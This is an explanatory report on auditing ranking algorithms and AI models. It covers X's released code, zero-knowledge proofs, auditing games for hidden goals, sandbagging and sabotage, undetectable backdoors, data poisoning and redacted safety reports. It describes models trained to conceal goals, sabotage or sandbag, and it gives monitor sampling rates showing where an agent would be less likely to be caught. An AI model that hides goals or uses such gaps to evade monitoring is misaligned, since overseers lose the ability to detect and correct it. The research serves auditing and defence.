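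Twitter left out the trained models and the data behind them, which would have exposed users' private behaviour. Without them, nobody could work out why the feed had recommended one post over another. It also left out most of the software that detects rule-breaking posts, because it feared people would game it. CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, called the release "transparency theater".

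Readers found labels in the code such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_democrat". Anil Dash, who ran the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the explanation for them was probably boring. Twitter soon deleted code that counted how often it served posts from particular groups of users, but according to a commentary at CSMaP, deleting something from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, doesn't make it go away.

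X then stopped updating the 2023 release. According to PPC Land (2026), Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish a new version within seven days and another every four weeks, and X's engineers announced the release on 20 January. A model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, now did nearly all the ranking. This time X withheld the multipliers "for security reasons", as well as the trained model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and that nobody could use it for a real audit.

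Four months later, X had not updated the repository, as BeInCrypto reported in *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise*. On 15 May, X (2026) added a small trained model with two layers so that people could run the code, but it still had not published the multipliers.

The release of 13 August was much fuller. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the multipliers, which include these:

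| Predicted action | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Click "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The multipliers apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of likes and reports. Some readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.4% chance of replying and a 0.003% chance of reporting it. The like and reply predictions each add 0.02 to the post's score, and the report prediction subtracts about 0.007.

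X also published the filters that Twitter had held back in 2023. Posts with certain labels, including some for spam, stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from strangers' recommendations, so a post can keep getting likes from regular readers while new readers stop arriving. A trial tool called Under the Hood lets some users download a summary of the labels that X applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. Honest users can use it to learn about a restriction they could previously only suspect. Spammers can use it too, but a monthly summary is a slow way to find out which posts trigger a filter.

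### Attempts to game the rules

People tried to exploit the code as soon as it appeared. After the January release, one post with more than 350,000 views told users that X would reward conversation, and others recommended video or sticking to one subject. Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. *x-algo* (2026) turned the May code into a "growth toolkit" that scores and rewrites posts, although X's May release had no multipliers.

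The August figures gave marketers more detail on which to base advice. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advises musicians on native video, "reply loops" and penalties for links. The advice about links shows how hard the code is to read. Antipov's list gives a predicted click on an outside link a small positive multiplier of 0.2, so any penalty would have to come from elsewhere in the system.

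It is hard to tell whether attempts to game the formula work. A musician who asks fans to copy her links benefits only if this changes what the model predicts about other viewers, and only X can measure whether it does. She doesn't gain 20 points for each copy. This makes the formula harder to game than a published credit score, where applicants know exactly what they gain.

Coordinated reporting is a more serious worry. Critics quoted by BeInCrypto thought groups of bots could suppress a post by reporting it. X's comments in the August code describe two defences. A report affects ranking only if the post appeared in the reporter's home feed, so a group that opens the post from a link in a chat should have little effect. Reports also mainly affect recommendations to people who behave like the reporters. If X has described them accurately, both defences still work now that the code is public.

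The boost for new authors looks easier to abuse. It can lift a recent post to around 15th place in a feed if the author has fewer than about 1,000 followers, and a spammer can open many small accounts. X varies some of the settings between experimental groups, which makes the boost less predictable.

### Grok's published instructions

xAI turned to publication after an embarrassment. In May 2025 Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a user's message. It began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

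Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Readers of the published prompt noticed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted the instruction. But xAI later traced the problem to an update elsewhere in the system, which had restored outdated instructions for about 16 hours. Outsiders had found a plausible cause in the published prompt but couldn't see the rest of the system.

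Publishing the prompt also does little to expose an employee's secret edit to the running prompt, the kind of change that led xAI to publish it. The employee has no reason to update the copy on GitHub. Users can try to get Grok to recite its instructions and compare them with the file, but a model can leave things out or make them up.

### Whether the published code is the running code

In January X described its published model as only "representative" of the one it used internally. The August release contains the code that trains and serves the real model, with synthetic data and scaled-down settings for experiments. But training on synthetic data produces a different model from X's, so the same code will produce different rankings.

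Users can't settle the matter by comparing feeds, because X builds each one from the user's own history. Social Media Today reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested giving a language model the source code and one's account data to find out what affects a post's visibility. That might explain what the published code would do, but it can't show what X's servers did.

Musk seems to accept that this is a problem. In July he promised to publish everything "with no exceptions" and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that X runs the published code (Hutchinson, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026). Ten days later X had not named the reviewers or explained how they would work, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). Pensler writes in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers saw the ranking code before the August release, but reading the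 code doesn't confirm that X's servers run it, and even a proper inspection of the servers would cover only the day of the visit.

### How to prove a model's output

In April 2023, less than three weeks after Twitter's first release, Daniel Kang, a computer scientist now at the University of Illinois, proposed checking the algorithm with zero-knowledge proofs. "The weights remain hidden! How can we trust it?" he asked in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced. He meant the weights inside the trained model, which Twitter could keep secret under his proposal. It would work roughly like this:

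1. Twitter publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It translates the model's calculation into a long list of equations, called arithmetic constraints.
3. Each time the model scores a post, Twitter fills in all the intermediate numbers and produces a proof that they satisfy the equations and that the weights match the commitment.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment and the published equations.

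The equations can use only addition and multiplication of whole numbers (with remainders after division by a large prime), so even a simple division takes some ingenuity. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, a team that included Kang, show how to divide a by c and round to the nearest whole number b. The prover supplies b and a remainder r, and the equation is

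2a + c = 2cb + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

For example, 18 divided by 5 is 3.6, which rounds to 4. The left side of the equation is 41, and with b = 4 the right side is 40 + r, so r is 1. A prover who falsely claimed the answer was 3 would need r to be 11, which is outside the allowed range. Correct rounding matters because always rounding down lowered one image model's accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. For functions that addition and multiplication can't easily express, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

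A model can need an enormous number of such equations, yet the proof takes milliseconds to check. The prover encodes the whole calculation in polynomials and commits to them. Two of these polynomials are equal everywhere if the calculation is correct and differ if any step is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points, so a verifier who tests one random point out of about 2^254 would miss the error less than once in 10^70 attempts. In practice the point comes from a hash of the commitments, so the prover can't pick a convenient one and the verifier doesn't have to take part. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe this combination as standard in modern systems.

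The proof is slow to produce. In 2023, Twitter described its main ranking model as having about 48 million weights, which is tiny compared with language models. That September, Kang complained that existing methods took six hours to verify it, and announced a faster system called TensorPlonk. X rebuilds a user's feed with every request, so it could not prove each ranking if that took anywhere near six hours.

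### ZKAudit

ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can also prove how a company trained its model. The company commits to its training data, proves every training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. An outsider can then ask a question about the data or the model, and the company publishes the answer with a proof that it computed the answer from the committed data or weights.

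They tried it on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights at full size, and on a small film recommender. One training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds to prove, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and about 10 milliseconds to check. Accuracy on three image datasets fell by no more than 0.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The estimated costs of the audits, based on cloud computing prices, varied widely:

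| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Where does this film rank for this user, to within 5 percentage points? | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training images resemble a claimant's work? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the company had trained the model differently? | $8,456 |

The film ranking is a test for censorship. A user who suspects that the company is suppressing an item can ask how it scores against a random sample of others. For 90% confidence in a margin of error ε, a standard bound requires

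ln(20) / (2ε²)

samples, which is 600 for 5 points and 14,979 for 1 point. A margin five times narrower takes 25 times as many samples, and the cost rises in the same proportion.

These cheap audits require an expensive first step if the user also wants proof of the training. The last audit in the table costs $8,456 and proves the training twice, so proving it once must cost around $4,200. That is for 900,188 ratings of 3,706 films, and X handles far more posts. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the average of $13 million that a large American company pays for a financial audit. The comparison is a little generous, because a financial audit covers the whole company and this one covers a small model.

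X would also have to prove how it selected and filtered posts, in addition to the score. Its software picks a small set of candidates from millions of posts before the main model ranks those candidates, and filters can remove a post entirely. Otherwise, a user whose post was removed because of a spam label could receive a valid proof that the model had scored it highly.

But a zero-knowledge proof could have resolved the conflict over the multipliers in January. X could have committed to them and proved that it used the same ones for everybody, without revealing them to people who wanted to game the feed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes this kind of control for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. Its design relies on hardware attestation instead of zero-knowledge proofs, because proofs for models with tens of billions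 of weights are still "computationally prohibitive".

### The cost for language models

Proofs have become much faster, though. In 2024 a system called zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-weight language model in under 15 minutes. In 2025 the zkPyTorch paper reported about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Both models are more than a hundred times the size of Twitter's 2023 ranking model.

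This is still far too slow for a chatbot. At 150 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours to prove. The work can be split among more computers, but that costs more money. The strongest commercial models are also probably much larger than 8 billion weights.

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use against evidence from four vendors. It finds that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The latter finding may understate what proofs could eventually do, because someone who checks a proof doesn't have to trust the computer that produced it, even if a hostile government owns that computer.

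### Spot checks and proofs on demand

Proving a random sample of a company's answers can be enough to make cheating risky. In IMMACULATE, a system described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, the company records all its answers in a chain of hashes and proves only the sample. It has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. Otherwise it could comply only for the audit, as Volkswagen did with software that cut its cars' emissions when it detected a test.

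Spot checks work well against widespread cheating. If a company uses the wrong model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Rare cheating takes far more checks to detect. The hidden limit that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5 would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor would have needed about 10,000 checks for the same chance of finding an affected answer. If a company singled out one journalist among millions of users, random checks would almost certainly miss it.

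Other systems make each check faster. Arc replaces full proofs with shorter cryptographic receipts and can be up to 10,000 times faster than some earlier methods of tying an audit to committed data. Priveri splits the model's calculation between several parties and inserts test questions at random. It took 22.1 seconds on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. But it depends on the parties not conspiring with one another, which is hard to trust if the company under suspicion chooses them.

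The journalist would be better off with a proof on demand. She could dispute one ranking or answer, and the company would then have to prove that it came from the committed model. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are the right tool for this kind of audit, because a few slow proofs are practical and methods that need less computation can't offer the same guarantees. As with proofs about watermarks, she would need a law or contract that obliged the company to respond, and the company would need to have recorded each input.

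### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows only that the committed model produced the output. If X had committed to a model that favoured Musk's posts, every proof would be valid and his posts would still come first. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that he would most like to see X's training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else the designers consider. Auditors can use ZKAudit to answer specific questions about such data, but they have to think of the right questions.

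Proving how a model was trained doesn't solve this either. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training examples. The company would commit to the poisoned data and truthfully prove that it had trained on them. A chatbot trained to write unsafe code whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase would pass every check, because the unsafe code would be the correct output of its weights.

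## Hidden goals planted in a model and the auditors who look for them

Proving that a chatbot's answers came from a particular model is of little use if somebody has trained that model to pursue a hidden goal. The company that made the model could plant such a goal, as could an intruder who tampered with its training. The goal acts as a hidden control on what users get, and nobody can find it by reading the model's billions of weights like ordinary code. Auditors therefore have to look for it by testing the model, examining its internal activity or going through its training data.

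*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks such hidden changes by sophistication. The least sophisticated is a lean towards one government's views, which ordinary testing usually reveals. Next is a backdoor that a trigger phrase activates. The most sophisticated is a secret loyalty, where the model works for a particular person or state in many situations without a trigger.

An attacker can sometimes tamper with a model without breaking into the developer's systems. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training, and users could then get past the safety rules of its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne also cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

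### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to test auditors. One team plants a goal in a model, and other teams try to find out what it is. The organisers know the right answer, which they wouldn't with an ordinary model.

Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit biases in the reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. If the reward model gives higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, a chatbot can raise its score by adding chocolate to every recipe. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers made an open copy. They trained it on invented documents and examples of the behaviour, then used pairs of better and worse answers to teach it not to disclose the goal. The copy had 52 unusual behaviours,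 all serving the same goal.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the goal. Asking the model directly did not work, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) puts the success rate of direct questions at 0% under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, could recover the goal. Auditors could also make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it had learned to hide the goal only when writing as the assistant.

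Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and people can't play again once they know the answer. AI agents can, because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and training data found the goal in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were the key to winning. (Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be flattering.)

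Anthropic later reused the game to test a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain English. In *Natural language autoencoders*, the target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that adds chocolate to recipes and asks for tips. The technical paper, on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that agents did better with the tool than without it. Agents with the tool could succeed even without the training data, which outside auditors rarely get, but they still needed access to the inside of the model.

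### Detection rates by type of access

The original game had one target model, while AuditBench has 56, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models in two ways not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

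| What the auditor can do | Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the model | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Give it raw text to continue, outside the chat format | Text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Read or change its internal activity | The best such tool | 44% |
| Attach extra weights to it | Introspection adapter | 59% |

The last two figures come from Shenoy and colleagues. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes any copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor attaches the adapter to a suspect model and asks the model about itself. The researchers say their adapter beat the next best tool by six percentage points, but the text completion figure in AuditBench is only one point below the adapter's. On the open copy of the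 2025 model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, up from two without it, but never the goal behind them.

Auditors can use text completion without access to the weights, but in AuditBench its success depended on how the behaviour was planted. It found up to 87% of behaviours in models trained on documents describing those behaviours, probably because continuing a document resembles that training. When models had instead learned from example conversations and undergone the stronger form of training against disclosure, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. An attacker who had read the paper would presumably use this combination.

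More access can also mislead an auditor. One tool changes a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The auditing agent then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate when chatting with the models.

### Secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower goal than most of those in AuditBench. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to encourage political violence or sabotage only when the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The models refused when it would help a different politician, and behaved normally with other users. They showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions.

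Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking inside them, giving the auditor more information each time. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor knew that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. Only telling the auditor the politician's name helped. Even then, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most techniques never worked.

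An auditor could try every plausible name and condition, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 test conversations for each combination, the audit would need two million conversations. It would also produce false alarms. When auditors supplied both the name and the condition, the smallest Qwen model looked loyal in 70% of tests before anyone had trained it to be.

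Access to the weights may make a blind search more practical. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for the prompts on which the two differ most.

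One of the test models quoted Voldemort to users who were obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked prompts about the books towards the top of the list, although it had no information about the trigger. It scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.18. The team also looked for political censorship in the ordinary version of Qwen 2.5, a control that the researchers had not planted. There the method scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The method needs test prompts that come close to the trigger, and the team had specified a few of these by hand.

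### False alarms and deliberate decoys

Auditors also have to recognize harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute looked for sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is during a test. A "red team" prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. It gave them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditors could read the models' internal activity and spent 160 hours on the task. They judged only one of the five correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless models and missing one that sandbagged. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right.

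Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that acted openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an automated agent correctly classified all five in two hours. The agent's own summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it by averaging its scores over thousands of conversations.

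These results support Anthropic's narrower claim that it would notice a current model openly sabotaging the company. They provide little evidence about cases where a company plants a goal on purpose and trains the model to pass audits, which is closer to what the British red team did.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may improve these detection rates, but only up to a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns an accurate classifier with a backdoor, and secretly sells customers a service that gets any application approved by changing a few of its digits.

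Suppose honest training produces a classifier h, which gives 1 for approval and −1 for rejection. The firm instead produces a classifier g and a secret backdoor key. With the key it can turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, for which

g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell g from h. Here "efficient" means that the running time doesn't explode as the model grows. What Goldwasser and colleagues proved depends on the auditor's access:

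| Auditor's access | Models covered | What no efficient auditor can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any model | Find one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | Random Fourier features | Tell the backdoored model from a clean one | Certain lattice problems are hard |
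| The same | Networks with one hidden layer of simple units called ReLUs | Tell the backdoored model from a clean one | The "planted clique" problem is hard |

The result for queries relies on a signature checker hidden in the classifier, which tests whether some insignificant digits of the application form a valid signature of the rest. The classifier reverses its decision if they do and works normally otherwise. Only the firm has the private key, so the bank would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. Seeing other customers' doctored applications wouldn't help, because each signature fits only one application. The firm can use any secure signature scheme, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found this year would matter only if they broke every such scheme. But an auditor with the weights might notice the checker.

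More surprisingly, a firm can hide tampering even from an auditor with full access to a random Fourier features model. Such a model measures its data with randomly drawn waves and fits a simple classifier to the measurements. The firm uses the correct training program and data, and cheats only when it draws the waves. It picks numbers that line up in a direction only it knows, and pushing an application in that direction changes the decision. Like the points in Dual_EC_DRBG, these numbers look the same as honestly chosen ones.

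Both these models are far simpler than a modern language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the method extends to other popular kinds of training. So their paper doesn't prove that auditors who have a chatbot's weights must fail, but it does mean that an audit that finds no backdoor can't prove in general that the model has none.

Someone who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power than the firm that does the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for backdoors in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the training program can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same program, so the attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In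 experiments on four language models, a rule with a simple key worked for the attacker, and the defender could recover it. With a cryptographically hard key, both did no better than chance.

That is useful after an attack, when investigators have examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, but less useful to an auditor who has no such examples and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

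The bank might not need to find the backdoor if it can stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive a little more training of the classifier, so the bank can't rely on that to disrupt them. It could instead add random noise to each application before classifying it, which would spoil the signature. This works only if the bank knows roughly how much the firm's customers will change their applications. A firm that expects the noise can use bigger changes, and enough noise to stop those might ruin the decisions on honest applications.

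*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger remedy for some problems. It uses random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random ones. Suppose a model is supposed to multiply by 3, and somebody may have planted a wrong answer for the input 7. The user picks a random number, say 100, and asks about 100 and 107 instead of 7. The model returns 300 and 321, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The model never receives 7 as an input, so the backdoor isn't triggered. The user can repeat this with other random numbers in case the model gives a wrong answer for one of the inputs.

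Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a method of this kind removes every backdoor, without access to the weights, if the correct answers are close to a function with a suitable mathematical structure. Multiplication by 3 has such a structure, but a request to write a legal brief has no obvious equivalent, so the method is still far from being able to protect a chatbot.

For language models, the most encouraging evidence comes from Taylor and colleagues. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it unreliable for identifying the sandbagging ones, but the institute could still measure what each model was able to do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training before they test for dangerous abilities, but warn that models with goals of their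 own may resist it better than the ones in the game. The training also only helps if the auditors know which ability to test and have a correct answer to train on, and they wouldn't have either for an unknown loyalty.

### Recording how a model was made

If some backdoors leave no detectable trace in the finished model, the alternative is to check how the developer made it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a firm could prove that it ran an agreed training program correctly, although such proofs are so far practical only for small models. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their own attack is hidden there. The customer could supply these numbers, or several organisations could generate them together, as they could for curve seeds. This assumes that the customer knows which program to ask for, but a bank that hires a firm for its expertise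 can't easily tell whether the program itself is a bad choice.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records of what data went into a model and where it came from, and tamper-proof logs of the systems that train it. These are a good defence against an intruder, especially if the developer commits to the data, the program and the weights at each stage. But a dishonest developer can still commit to poisoned data, so somebody independent has to examine the data as well.

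That examination can work where questioning the model fails. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned loyalty examples with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples for signs of trouble. When one example in eight was poisoned, five of the seven worst-rated samples were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated samples was. In every mixture Haiku flagged at least one poisoned sample, which would be enough to start an investigation.

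Real poisoned documents could be much rarer. If an attacker hid 250 among 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including one. The auditors would have to screen everything, so they would need the whole dataset, not just samples the developer chose. Researchers have also found ways to pass a trait to a model through data that looks harmless.

Shenoy and colleagues tested an attack in which the training data is either harmless or encrypted, so reading it may not reveal the attack. Their nine models answered harmful requests only when both the request and the reply were encrypted. The introspection adapter had not been trained on encrypted text, but it detected the loss of safety limits in 58% of trials, and at least once in seven of the nine models.

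## Safety reports published with redactions

Few outsiders will ever examine a leading model's weights or training data. Most have to rely on the developer's own account of its tests and safeguards, which is often redacted, although a regulator or a chosen reviewer may see more. In theory, this arrangement keeps useful details from attackers while someone outside the company checks that the redactions don't hide anything important. Rules in California, New York and the European Union all include versions of this compromise.

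### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Each of them must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments. A system card can serve as this report, according to the law firm ZwillGen. (Anthropic revealed Fable 5's hidden limit in one.)

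Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to send it to anyone.

Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt. Officials can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public can't get them through a records request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Mayer Brown (2025) notes that developers also may not make materially false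 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It would have required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security office, and to hire an independent auditor every year. Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it closely tracks California's law, which has neither requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

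Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must send the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each of their most powerful models. They can redact these reports only where national security law requires it. The public gets only summaries, and only when they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Signing is voluntary, but developers must still meet the AI Act duties behind the code.

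| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A risk framework and a report on each model | Much the same as in California | Summaries, where needed |
| What developers may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as in California | Commercial secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |
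| Who receives the full text | Nobody automatically | State officials, under the original version | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion is $300 million. A company of that size could treat a $1 million fine as a small cost of keeping something embarrassing out of a report.

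Congress could override both state laws but hasn't. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by order. Anthropic has opposed federal pre-emption, and its August risk report listed this opposition among the benefits of its work. Yet a draft federal bill that later leaked from the company would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

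### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is a 186-page assessment of whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic writes these reports under its own voluntary policy. In this one, the company raised its risk estimate for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

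Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives four main reasons for redacting such a report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. In August it removed at least three kinds of material:

- Weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's own use of AI agents, including simple ways to switch the monitoring off.
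- Caveats about the security of its model weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts ten listed controls, with redacted caveats on six of them, and readers can't tell which six.
- One whole entry in a list of safety failures, which Anthropic withheld for public safety reasons, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026).

### How much the redactions protect

It is reasonable to hide the caveats about weight security. Someone trying to steal a model gets few attempts, and each one risks discovery, so Swire's reasons for expecting a secret to leak quickly apply less here than to a chatbot's filter. If thieves knew which six controls had flaws, they could start with those. But the redaction probably does little against the most capable thieves. Anthropic admits that its security isn't designed to stop a nation state with newly discovered software flaws, and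 a state might find the weak points for itself.

The monitoring weaknesses are a more unusual case because the model itself is one of the possible attackers. Anthropic wanted to keep these details out of search indexes and training data, where a future Claude might learn them. It also asked several models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, and none mentioned the ones it had withheld. This is some evidence that withholding them is worthwhile, although a model that planned to use a weakness would have a good reason not to mention it.

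Redacting a published safety report does not hide a weakness from a model inside the company that can read the original. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft report and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model evidently read at least one passage that the public can't.

Anthropic also left in many details that a misbehaving agent could use. In one stage of monitoring, a second model checks 25% of potentially harmful actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. If the checks are random and independent, an agent that takes ten harmful actions has a 94% chance of having at least one checked at the 25% rate, and a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate. Other monitors raise the actual chances, but an agent that read these figures would still know where it was less likely to be caught.

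Without the figures, outsiders would not have known how thin the coverage was in places. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) was grateful that the company had disclosed so much, and would not have expected it to admit so many mistakes. If companies had to publish everything or nothing, they would probably publish much less.

### What redactions can hide

The redaction that slows a thief also prevents honest readers from judging the evidence. The redacted caveats on the six controls might be trivial, or they might mean some of the controls hardly work.

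The incident left out of the report is more troubling. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the 24-minute review by Mythos 5. The model rated the incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. It wrote that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". It also described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't restore the incident.

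Mythos 5 is a Claude model, so it was not an independent reviewer of a report on Claude models, and its review included this caveat. But the criticism went against Anthropic's interest, which makes it more believable, and it gave readers a reason to ask about a passage they would otherwise have seen only as a redaction. Mowshowitz was also worried that Anthropic described the published failures as only a "representative sample". He thought the report was good news on balance, provided the company was not leaving out the worst failures.

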